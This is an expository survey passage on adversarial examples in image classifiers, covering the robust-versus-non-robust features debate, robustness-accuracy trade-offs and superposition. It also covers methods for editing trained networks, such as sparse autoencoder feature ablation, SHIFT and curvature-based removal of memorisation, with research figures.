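An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network answer wrongly. A classifier that labelled a photograph a dog may label it a plane after a change too small for a person to notice. Researchers usually find the change by gradient descent, the same method that trains the network, but they adjust the pixels instead of the weights. Each small step lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class. After each step, they cut back any change from the original that is larger than a limit ε. A common limit is 8 on the 0 to 255 brightness scale for each colour in a pixel.

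Ordinary training gives almost no protection. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) trained a network that correctly classified 93.8% of the test pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Under an attack of this size, it classified none of them correctly.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that the errors networks make on adversarial examples can come from features that help them classify ordinary pictures. Many researchers had regarded these errors as flaws in the network with no basis in the data.

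### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that computes a number from a picture. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average. It is robust if it still agrees on average after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to every picture:

useful: average of y·f(x) > 0

robust: average of the lowest possible y·f(x + δ) > 0

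A useful, non-robust feature predicts the correct label in unaltered pictures, but not reliably in pictures an attacker has altered. Suppose the outline of an animal has an average agreement of 0.8 with the correct label, which an attacker can lower by 0.1. Suppose also that a fine texture in its fur has an average agreement of 0.5, which an attacker can lower by 0.9. After the attack, the outline's agreement is 0.7, but the texture's is −0.4, so the texture points to the wrong class. Ordinary training uses both features because its loss depends only on how well they predict the label in the unaltered pictures.

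### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether networks really use such features with the following procedure:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on normal pictures.
2. Choose a new class for each training picture, either at random or by a fixed rule (every dog becomes a frog, for example).
3. Change the picture slightly until the classifier assigns it to the new class.
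4. Replace its label with the new class.
5. Train a new network on these pictures alone, and test it on normal pictures with their true labels.

A person looking at the new training set would see dogs labelled "frog". The network trained on it still classified normal pictures with accuracy well above the 10% that guessing would achieve on CIFAR-10. If the small changes had only exploited peculiarities of the original classifier, the new network could not have learned from them what real frogs look like. The table also includes results for photographs from a subset of the ImageNet classes.

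| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| normal pictures | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| changed and relabelled at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| changed and relabelled by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

With random relabelling, the animal a person sees in a training picture gives no information about the picture's label. The new network must therefore have learned from the small changes, although these may include robust features as well as non-robust ones. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) found that faint traces of robust features could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an accuracy of 88%.

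The fixed rule makes this explanation less likely. The visible animal now predicts the training label perfectly, but a network that used it would label every normal dog a frog and score 0% on the test. The new network still classified 43.7% of the normal pictures correctly, even though much stronger visible evidence had favoured the wrong label throughout training.

The same features may explain why an attack designed for one network often works on another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures. They also trained the same designs in the ordinary way and tested them against attacks made for the original classifier. The designs that had learned more from the relabelled pictures were easier to fool.

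A further experiment used a training set that contained mainly robust features. To build it, the researchers started with a network that already resisted attacks. For each training picture, they took an unrelated picture and altered it until it produced nearly the same activations as the training picture in the network's second-to-last layer. Ordinary training on the altered pictures then gave a new network considerable robustness. Filtering the data can therefore partly separate robust features from non-robust ones, but this method requires a robust network to begin with.

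### Perturbations that teach a network nothing

Other adversarial examples seem to be flaws of a particular network. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, searched for changes to images that fooled one CIFAR-10 network while ten others, trained from different random starting points, still gave the right answer. These changes fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. An ordinary attack fooled the newly trained network 52.1% of the time.

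Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule. A network trained on the new kind of change classified only 2.5% of normal pictures correctly and gave the label that follows from the rule, such as "frog" for a dog, 75.9% of the time. With ordinary attacks under the same limit, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%, so how much a network learns from non-robust features also depends on the attack.

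Another of Nakkiran's experiments shows that memorisation can make a network fragile. The task was to tell black squares from white ones, with slight noise in the pixels and wrong labels on 10% of the pictures. If black is −1 and white is +1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 squares until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including nearly all the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 could then reverse its answer on almost every test picture. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, before it had memorised the wrong labels.

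In a response published with Nakkiran's article, Ilyas and colleagues say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. Fixing the flaws that cause the others would still leave the examples that come from useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, a 2026 paper, keeps this distinction and calls the examples that don't come from useful features "adversarial bugs".

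Nakkiran also points out that non-robust features can mislead someone who inspects the training data. Suppose an attacker changes each picture of a dog slightly towards "frog" but keeps the label "dog", and does the same for the other classes. By the symmetry of the labels, a network trained on these pictures should make the corresponding mistake on normal pictures, such as calling frogs dogs, 43.7% of the time. Someone inspecting the training data would see only normal-looking pictures with correct labels.

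### How fragile features differ from backgrounds

Ordinary training teaches a network to use a fragile texture, like the background in Waterbirds, because it predicts the label. But the background fails on natural pictures, such as a landbird in front of a lake, while the texture still predicts the class in normal test pictures. By the definition based on later use, the texture is therefore spurious only where someone may tamper with the input. It helps the network generalise in a private photo archive, but causes errors when the same network is used as a filter that people try to evade. Ablating the texture would remove correct answers along with those errors.

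Fragile features may also be entangled with robust ones. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many fragile features respond to small pieces of meaningful features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful fragile features are, and proposes the stricter test of whether a network can learn good general representations from them alone.

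Making a network rely less on the background requires pictures in which the background doesn't match the bird. For fragile features, an attack can automatically produce pictures in which the features don't match the label. Adversarial training searches for the worst permitted change to each training picture and trains the network to still give the original label. The developer doesn't need to know which features are fragile, but must use knowledge from outside the data to decide how large a change should never affect the answer.

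### A model in which robustness lowers accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers standard accuracy (accuracy on unaltered pictures). In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that it could raise standard accuracy when there were few training examples, especially with handwritten digits, but lowered it on the full datasets. They also constructed a task in which some loss of standard accuracy is unavoidable, even with unlimited data.

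Each example has a label y of +1 or −1, one robust feature and d weak ones. The robust feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each weak feature is ηy plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, where η is small. If p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it has the right sign 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the robust feature.

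An attacker who can change every feature by 2η, or 0.06, can shift the average of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03. A classifier that relies on them is then right only 0.1% of the time. The same attacker can barely affect the robust feature, which would have to change by more than 1 to switch sign.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that this limits every possible classifier. If its standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, and the attacker can change each feature by at least 2η, its accuracy under attack is at most

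δ·p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95, this is 19δ.

| Standard accuracy | Highest possible accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 99% | 19% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

When the robust feature is right and the attacker has reversed the weak ones, an attacked example looks exactly like an unaltered example of the other class whose robust feature is wrong, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. Such unaltered examples make up 5% of the normal data, while the attacked ones make up 95% of the attacked data. A classifier with a standard error of 1% can be wrong on at most a fifth of that 5%, so it can be right on at most a fifth of that 95%, which is 19% of the attacked data. Making its errors on other normal examples would help it even less.

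*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that this attacker does not produce proper adversarial examples. People normally expect an adversarial change to leave the right answer the same. In the case the paper discusses, however, the robust feature was already wrong, so once the attacker reverses the weak feature, all the evidence points to the other class. The bound is correct for the task that Tsipras and colleagues define, but its relevance to photographs depends on whether small changes to them can likewise make one class look like another.

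### Whether photographs have the same conflict

Yang and colleagues measured how far apart the classes are in four image datasets. They defined the distance between two pictures as the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training pictures from different classes were 0.212 apart, about seven times the usual attack limit of 0.031. The other datasets also had enough separation, except for a few duplicated or very noisy pictures.

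They prove that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists if the classes are at least twice the attack limit apart. This classifier assigns a picture to the class with the nearest member. If two classes are at least 0.212 apart and an attack moves a picture by at most 0.031, the picture stays within 0.031 of its own class and at least 0.181 from the other, so the answer stays the same. The task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed does not meet this condition, because its noise makes the two classes overlap.

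The proof assumes a classifier with access to every possible member of each class. A real network has only a sample, so the training picture nearest to a new one may belong to the wrong class. The theorem therefore shows that the conflict isn't inherent in data of this kind, but not how to learn the right classifier. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists but standard training produces an accurate, fragile one. Both classifiers fit the ordinary data equally well, as in the identification problem.

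Yang and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to training methods that generalise badly. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.8% of its training pictures, and about 93% under attack, so accuracy and robustness hardly conflicted on those pictures. On new pictures, the figures fell to 83.5% and 43.5%.

Dropout, which switches off random units during training to improve generalisation, reduced the problem. On a dataset of house numbers, it raised the standard accuracy of one robust training method from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. An ordinary network with dropout reached 96.7% standard accuracy. Dropout helped much less on CIFAR-10, where the most robust network had a standard accuracy of 84.7%, about nine points below an ordinary one.

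### The gap in 2026

Robust networks have improved considerably since then. In April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, had a standard accuracy of 93.68% and an accuracy under attack of 73.71%. The model dates from 2024, and its developers added 300 million synthetic images to the training data. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the leading model had accuracies of 75.22% and 42.66%. It dates from 2023 and was trained with 50 million synthetic images.

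In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the standard accuracy of 186 adversarially trained models from the leaderboard with that of ordinary networks of identical architecture. The robust models were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate, depending on the dataset and the type of attack. One robust ImageNet model was 0.39 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart, but Bunzel took the ordinary ImageNet figures from an older training recipe, which may explain so small an advantage. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model of any design reached 99.5% accuracy, almost six points above the leading robust model.

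The progress supports Yang and colleagues' view that better generalisation can reduce the trade-off, since the leading models relied on large amounts of extra data. It doesn't show that better generalisation would close the rest of the gap. Even with 300 million additional images, one CIFAR-10 picture in four could be attacked successfully. Researchers still treat the trade-off as unsolved, and *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares its training method with nine others from the previous five years.

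### Superposition as a cause

If a network represents more features than it has dimensions, an attacker can influence one feature through others that overlap with it. Suppose, for example, that a network represents five classes as directions spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart, with dog next to cat and ship next to dog. Each class's score is the dot product of its direction and the picture's representation. A picture contains 1 unit of evidence for "cat" and 0.8 for "dog". Because the two directions overlap, the scores are 1.25 for cat and 1.11 for dog, and the network correctly classifies the picture as a cat.

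An attacker now adds 0.15 units of evidence for "ship". The ship direction has a positive dot product with the dog direction and a negative one with the cat direction, so the scores become 1.13 for cat and 1.16 for dog, and the answer changes to "dog". The picture still contains more evidence for a cat than for anything else. If the five directions were perpendicular, the added evidence would change only the ship score.

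Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this mechanism in small linear networks. They knew how much evidence each input contained for each class, so they could check that an attack had not changed the right answer. They also derived the most effective attack from the overlaps between directions, and the attacks they found by following the gradient closely matched it. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempts succeeded at any attack size they tried.

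The mechanism can also explain why attacks transfer between networks. When Stevinson and colleagues used independent input features, each network arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the features occurred together in a fixed pattern, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions, more superposition generally made the network easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They explain the relabelling experiment by proposing that attacks combine many useful features that interfere with one another. If so, a new network can still learn something true from the combinations. They also suggest that robustness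 lowers accuracy because a network with less superposition can represent fewer features.

Their evidence from a full-sized image network is less direct. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that try to reconstruct activations from a small number of features, and found smaller reconstruction errors for adversarially trained networks. They interpret this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. But Ilyas and colleagues' account predicts that adversarial training makes a network discard fragile features, which could also explain the smaller errors, since fewer features would remain to reconstruct.

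Stevinson and colleagues tested vision transformers by forcing their representations through a narrow layer just before the final one. On CIFAR-10, the overlaps between class directions accurately predicted how an attack would affect the other classes when this layer had two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89), but not when it had ten (0.16). The narrowest layer also reduced standard accuracy from 89.3% to 58.7%. In networks without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay made the representations use fewer dimensions, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

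Attacks still succeeded on the ten-dimensional networks, so overlap between the classes in the last layer cannot fully explain the vulnerability. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable. The remaining attacks might exploit interference in earlier layers, useful but fragile features, or flaws like those Nakkiran found. If interference were the main cause, widening a network might make it robust without losing any useful features, whereas removing features that are fragile in the data would reduce accuracy at any width. Gorton and Lewis could not test whether reducing superposition makes a full-sized network more robust, because they had no way to control superposition in networks of that size.

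## Interventions: removing parts of a trained network

A developer who finds a false association in a trained network may prefer to delete the part that causes it rather than retrain the network. This works only if some part carries the false association and little else. Single neurons rarely meet this condition, because most respond to several unrelated things. Researchers have therefore looked for directions in activation space that do, mostly with sparse autoencoders.

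### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation vector h as a sum of a few features from a long list:

h ≈ f₁φ₁ + f₂φ₂ + … + b

Each φ is a fixed direction of length one, each f is the strength of that feature in h (zero or positive), and b is a constant vector. The list contains many more features than h has dimensions, because the network may hold its features in superposition. Training minimises

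(reconstruction error)² + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + …)

where the second term pushes most of the strengths to zero and λ sets how hard it pushes. A researcher can then read the texts on which a feature is strongest and give it a name, such as "female pronouns". Ablating the feature means setting its strength to zero and rebuilding h. Steering means setting the strength to some other value.

This objective can merge two concepts into one feature. Suppose that every professor in the autoencoder's training text is a man, and that the network represents "professor" and "male" as perpendicular directions, each with a strength of 1. Two separate features would reconstruct the activation with a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. One feature pointing halfway between them would do it with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. In ordinary text, some professors are women, which favours separate features. The separation depends on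 exceptions in the data, as it does in last-layer retraining.

### Separate features with overlapping effects

Even when each feature matches one concept, changing a feature can affect other concepts. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this under favourable conditions. The researchers generated about 380,000 sentences from a grammar, so that they knew the voice, tense, sentiment and subject area of each. They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations of two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

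By the usual measures, the features were well separated. Most of them predicted only one concept, and simple classifiers recovered all four concepts from the features almost perfectly. The main flaw was that each concept was spread over several features, so a classifier generally needed about ten of them before its accuracy stopped improving.

To test control, Mueller and colleagues took the feature that best matched a concept, raised it to five times its highest normal strength, and measured how the log-odds of every concept changed in the model's last layer. They defined selectivity as

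|change in the target| / (sum of |changes| in all values of the other concepts)

The average ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the autoencoder and how strongly two of the concepts were correlated in the training sentences. At 0.25, the unwanted changes add up to four times the wanted one. They are spread over seven to nine other values (such as "past tense" or "science"), so each averages about half the size of the change in the target. The most selective feature scored 1.29.

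The features nevertheless seemed to occupy separate spaces. When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects (R² between 0.98 and 1.00, where 1 is a perfect match). Effects can add up this way even when each feature also changes the other's concept. For example, suppose steering the sentiment feature adds 2 to the score for positive sentiment and 1 to the score for science, while steering the science feature adds 0.5 and 2 to those scores. If the features don't interact, steering both adds 2.5 and 3.

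This is direct evidence that a network can represent concepts separately even when intervening on one also affects others. However, the sentences were much simpler than ordinary text. Raising a feature to five times its maximum also takes the model further from its normal state than ablation does, so deleting a feature may have smaller side effects. Mueller and colleagues also note, from earlier research, that the feature that detects a concept in the input may not be the one that controls it in the output.

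### Deleting gender from a profession classifier

Later work on repairing models by ablating autoencoder features builds on an experiment by Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training set, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. Gender therefore predicted the label perfectly, and the data contained no exceptions that could solve the identification problem.

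Their procedure, which they call SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each autoencoder feature contributes to the classifier's predictions, and keep the most important ones.
2. Have a person inspect each of these features and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the features judged irrelevant.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the original data with the ablations in place.

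The first step left 67 features. For each one, the researchers looked at the passages of ordinary text that activated it most and the words whose probability changed most when they ablated it. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant, including some that promoted words associated with women. They then tested the classifier on a balanced set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table shows how often the same predictions matched each person's profession and how often they matched the person's gender. A classifier that ignored gender would match gender 50% of the time.

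| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features ablated by human judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| the same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

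Choosing features by human judgement worked as well on average as choosing them with labels from the balanced set, and better on the worst group. A person knows that being a woman is not part of being a nurse, which the training data did not show. People could not judge neurons in the same way, because almost none had a recognisable meaning. The ablations had removed most of the gender signal, so the retrained classifier did not return to using gender, even though gender still predicted every label in its training data.

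The general idea is older than sparse autoencoders. Marks and colleagues credit earlier work that ablated attention heads in CLIP, a model that relates images to text. In *FIND* (2020), people looked at the words that activated each feature of a text classifier and chose which features to disable. This reduced gender bias on biographies without much loss of accuracy. On two datasets of abusive comments, however, disabling features by majority vote increased the bias. Many features responded to phrases that were both abusive and related to gender, so voters could not disable the gender association without also disabling a feature that detected abuse. One annotator then disabled every feature that involved gender words, even if it also detected abuse. This removed 18 of 30 features on average and reduced nearly all the measures of bias.

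### Whether the profession test was too easy

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automated SHIFT and extended it to product reviews. It scores an ablation by the share of the possible improvement that it achieves:

(accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

By this formula, Marks and colleagues' ablation scores (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86.

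Much of that score may come from a few words. The online post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* reports that ten of the 55 features act on individual words, before the model's first layer has processed them. Ablating only those ten gave an accuracy of 85.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, compared with 84% and 58.5% when only the other 45 were ablated.

A much simpler repair worked as well as the full procedure. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies, then training a classifier on the model's first layer, gave an accuracy of 93.7% and a worst-group accuracy of 89.2%. On the layer Marks and colleagues had used, the accuracy was only 86.5%. The post criticises the test, because a method can pass it by recognising a short list of words, and leaves open whether SHIFT would work on a harder one. A reply to the post accepts this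 but argues that SHIFT still has one advantage, because inspecting features can reveal a shortcut that nobody had noticed, whereas someone who deletes words must already know about it.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compares SHIFT with several alternatives on the same biographies, using three language models.

### Removing stereotypes while keeping recognition

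A classifier that only sorts professions can lose all information about gender without harm, but a general language model needs some of it, for instance to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Shan and Mueller therefore tested in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) whether a model could lose its stereotypes about professions and still recognise which names usually belong to men or women, or to members of different racial groups. Here, recognising names is the demographic inference that the model should keep.

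They used Gemma-2-9B, which assigned the expected gender to 87.3% of names and the expected race to 94.9%. From each layer they selected 100 autoencoder features, ranked either by their estimated effect on the model's answer (attribution) or by how closely they follow the presence of a demographic group (correlation). To measure bias, they asked the model to assign a gender or race to each of 41 professions and calculated how far its answers were from an even split.

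Ablating the features found by attribution reduced stereotypes about race and gender without lowering accuracy on names. In one case, it reduced the measured bias by 6% and raised the accuracy by 0.75%. The stereotyping was therefore partly separable from the accuracy on names, although most of the bias remained in that case.

Removing the features found by attribution worked for gender but increased the bias on education, where the model had to say what qualification a profession requires. For education, removing the features found by correlation worked better. Shan and Mueller conclude that each kind of bias needs its own intervention. A developer would therefore have to test interventions on each kind of bias separately.

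The measured bias also depends on the reference. For gender and race, any departure from an even split counts as bias, even one that matches the real workforce. For education, the reference is official labour statistics.

### Pruning memorised errors from an arithmetic network

Some unwanted behaviour follows no rule. For example, a network can fit random false labels in its training set only by memorising each one. *To grok or not to grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023) studies a case in which memorisation and generalisation affect the weights in visibly different ways.

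A network with 500 hidden neurons was trained on addition modulo 97, which works like a clock with 97 hours, so 60 + 50 gives 13. The training set contained half of all possible pairs of numbers, with 35% of the answers replaced by random ones. Without regularisation (measures such as weight decay that discourage overfitting), the network learned nearly all the false answers and still answered nearly all the unseen pairs correctly.

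Earlier mathematical work had produced an exact solution to this task, in which each neuron's weights form a wave as the input number goes from 0 to 96. The researchers could therefore look for neurons with wave-like weights. They broke each neuron's weights down into frequencies and computed the inverse participation ratio,

sum of (amplitude)⁴ / (sum of (amplitude)²)²

which is 1/97 when all frequencies are equally strong and rises towards 1 as a single frequency dominates. The neurons formed two groups, one with high ratios and one with low ratios.

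Pruning confirmed that the groups of neurons in this network did different jobs, so either group could be removed without disabling the other. When Doshi and colleagues deleted neurons one at a time, starting with the lowest ratio, accuracy on the false answers fell while accuracy on the correct training answers and on unseen pairs stayed high. When they started with the highest ratio, accuracy on unseen pairs fell, but the network still gave the false answers.

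Regularisation during training could achieve much the same result. With enough weight decay, nearly all the neurons developed wave-like weights, and the network gave the correct answer even for pairs whose training label was false. Its training accuracy settled at about 65%, because only that share of the training labels was correct, while its test accuracy reached 100%. Batch normalisation, which rescales the neurons' outputs during training, left the memorising neurons in place but reduced their influence. Too much weight decay destroyed the network's ability both to memorise and to generalise.

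The separation depends on the false answers being random. If a network instead learned to add one to every sum, its weights could form the same waves with a shifted phase, and their ratios would be just as high. The measure detects only whether a neuron takes part in a regular rule, which may be false.

### Finding memorisation through curvature

No exact solution is known for language or photographs, so a network's weights can't be compared with one. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) use the number of inputs that depend on a given part of the weights as a more general sign of memorisation.

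The curvature of the loss along a direction in weight space measures how sharply the loss bends when the weights move that way. Computing it for every pair of weights in a large model is impractical, so the researchers use an approximation called K-FAC. For one weight matrix W, it needs only two tables of averages:

A = average of a·aᵀ and G = average of g·gᵀ

Here a is the vector of activations entering the matrix, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. A records which input directions are usually active, and G records which output directions usually affect the loss. Merullo and colleagues computed both for a language model from about 20 million tokens. They drew the labels for the gradients from the model's own predictions, so they needed no labelled data for this step.

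Each table has a set of perpendicular principal directions (eigenvectors). If v is one of A's directions, with average squared activation μ, and u is one of G's, with average squared gradient λ, then u·vᵀ is a possible component of W that reads from v and writes to u. Its estimated curvature is λ·μ, and its size in W is uᵀWv. W is the sum of all these components, each multiplied by its size.

The edit keeps the components with the most curvature and sets the others to zero. Suppose G has λ values of 4 and 1, and A has μ values of 3 and 1. The four products are 12, 4, 3 and 1, which total 20. The first component accounts for 60% of the curvature, so keeping 75% requires the first two.

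Deleting directions with low curvature can target memorisation, even though earlier research found that the loss around a memorised example is unusually sharp, because the curvature is averaged over many inputs. Different memorised examples use different directions, so each of these directions is nearly flat on average, while directions that many inputs share remain curved. Suppose that every input activates direction v₁ with strength 1, while one input in a thousand activates direction v₂ with strength 5. For that one input, the squared activation is 25 along v₂ and 1 along v₁. Averaged over all thousand inputs, it is 0.025 along v₂ and 1 along v₁.

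Measurements on OLMo-2, a language model with seven billion parameters, were consistent with this. At one layer, memorised text activated the flattest half of the directions 23% more strongly than other text did, while the other text activated the most curved tenth 26% more strongly.

### Results of the curvature edit

For the vision experiment, Merullo and colleagues trained a transformer on ImageNet with random labels on 10% of the training images. They then edited its first and last layers, keeping 75% of the curvature. For comparison, they tried a simpler edit that keeps the largest singular values of each matrix and needs no data.

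| Vision model | Gives the false label | Gives the true label for those pictures | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| before editing | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| singular values | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |
| curvature | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |

Both edits removed most of the false labels, but the curvature edit recovered more of the true ones. This suggests that the network had learned to recognise the animals and objects in these pictures, and that the memorised labels had overridden the right answers. The curvature edit made up less than half of the difference in validation accuracy between the unedited network and one trained without any false labels, which reached 77.2%.

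In the language model, the unwanted behaviour was reciting training text word for word. The researchers collected passages for which the model, given 64 tokens, produced the next 48 exactly. They then edited three layers, keeping 60% of the curvature, which reduced exact recitation from 99.9% to 3.4% of passages. The rate after editing was 8.8% when they also counted answers that were at least three-quarters right.

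The edit also reduced exact recitation of the last eight tokens of famous historical quotations from 99.9% to 16.1%, although these quotations were not used to design it. A rival method, BalancedSubnet, uses examples of memorised text to learn which weights to remove. It reduced recitation of passages like its own examples to 6.0%, but the model still recited 60.0% of the quotations. A removal method's success can thus depend heavily on the examples used to design it.

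The simple edit based on singular values did about as well as the curvature edit in this model (3.0% of passages and 17.5% of quotations), so the advantage of curvature is clearer in the vision experiment.

Merullo and colleagues expect some of the memories to return after further training, and they don't claim to have erased them. Small positional changes to the prompts doubled the average length of the text that the edited model recited exactly, from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They also used labelled examples of memorised text to decide which layers to edit, although the edit itself doesn't need any.

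### What the language model lost

The edited model was somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, rose from 19.04 to 22.84, which is about 0.18 nats of extra loss per token. The damage to other abilities was very uneven.

| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
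| factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| arithmetic | 66–74% |

In one problem from the arithmetic tests, the model had to find the total number of sheep in three cities. Seattle has 20, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original model correctly worked out 80 for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse, then added the three numbers to get 260. After the edit, the model still reasoned correctly, writing the same steps and the same final addition, but it miscalculated the total as 220.

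It is uncertain why arithmetic suffers. The model may have memorised many small sums, or it may calculate with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use. In either case, arithmetic would depend on directions that look flat when averaged over ordinary text.

The gains in logic also need careful interpretation, because a correct final answer is weak evidence that the edit improved the model's logical reasoning. In one example from Merullo and colleagues, the edited model correctly evaluates a logical expression that the original got wrong, but its working repeats the original's mistake about one part of the expression. It reaches the right answer by also changing an "or" to an "and". The benchmark scores do show that logical reasoning largely survived the edit.

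The network retained common facts better than rare ones. Its accuracy on questions about a country's largest city changed little, while its accuracy on naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% of its original value. The ordering of facts by frequency is approximate, because it comes from an earlier model trained on different data. Still, the averaging should produce this pattern, since few inputs use a rare fact.

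### Why the edit might keep a spurious rule

These results suggest a limit that Merullo and colleagues did not test. Their edit removes what only a few examples share, whether true or false, so it may leave in place a spurious association that the network learned as a general rule.

In Bayat and colleagues' example of cows and camels, every picture would activate the background direction, but only one picture would activate the direction for a given cow's specks. So the curvature edit would probably delete the memorised exceptions and keep the background rule. The false labels in the vision experiment, by contrast, were random and followed no rule that many pictures could share.

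In a language model, the outcome would depend on how often ordinary text uses the rule. If text rarely mentions which programming languages people use, the link from Paris to Java might be flat enough for the edit to remove it. The edit might then also remove an equally rare true link, which would be just as flat. It is no better at distinguishing true rules from false ones than the norms that explain why the model learned them.

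### Side effects of editing one fact

A developer may want to correct a single fact, for instance to teach a model that Raul codes in Python and not in Java. One approach is to change a weight matrix W so that its output for Raul's vector k changes by a chosen amount d. The smallest such change is

ΔW = d·kᵀ / ‖k‖²

The edit changes the output for any other vector k′ by d·(k·k′)/‖k‖². If Alice's vector has the same length as Raul's and a cosine similarity of 0.9 with it, her output moves by 90% of the correction. Alice does code in Java, so the edit may introduce an error about her.

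A more careful edit minimises the average disturbance to ordinary inputs. It uses the same table A as the curvature method:

ΔW = d·(A⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀA⁻¹k)

Suppose that Raul's vector has a strength of 1 in both directions from the earlier example, whose average squared activations are 1 and 0.025. Then A⁻¹k is (1, 40), and dividing by 41 gives (0.02, 0.98). An input with a strength of 1 in only the common direction moves by about 2% of d, and one with a strength of 1 in only the rare direction moves by about 98%. Ordinary text would therefore hardly change, but another rare fact that used the same direction could change almost completely.

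This calculation applies to a single linear layer, but it fits the evidence from the curvature edit that rare facts rely on directions most text doesn't use. If full-sized models behave similarly, perplexity is a poor test of a fact edit, because it averages over text in which rare facts seldom matter. A better test would include questions about facts as obscure as the edited one and about people similar to its subject.

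An edit can also change too little. If a developer edits a model's stored fact about Raul's home from Paris to Lisbon, the model should become more likely to infer that he speaks Portuguese. If the model has stored "Raul speaks French" separately, it will still answer that he speaks French. An edit that changes nothing else would also prevent this inference.

### The methods compared

The next table applies the four measurements of a fair test. A dash means that the main experiments did not include the measurement.

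| Method | The error itself | A wanted inference of the same kind | General capability | Inputs not used in the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues' ablation, before retraining | match with gender 87.4% → 54.0% | match with profession 61.9% → 88.5% | — | worst group in balanced biographies 24.4% → 76.0% |
| Shan and Mueller's ablation | less bias on gender and race, mixed results on education | recognition of names preserved | — | a separate test of gender stereotypes |
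| Doshi and colleagues' pruning | fewer false answers | correct training answers kept | the network has only one task | accuracy on unseen pairs stays high |
| Curvature edit, vision | false labels 81.6% → 3.5% | true labels for the same pictures 10.5% → 66.5% | the network has only one task | validation accuracy 67.0% → 71.7% |
| Curvature edit, language | recitation 99.9% → 3.4% | facts from memory keep 74–86% | perplexity 19.04 → 22.84, arithmetic keeps 66–74% | recitation of quotations 99.9% → 16.1% |

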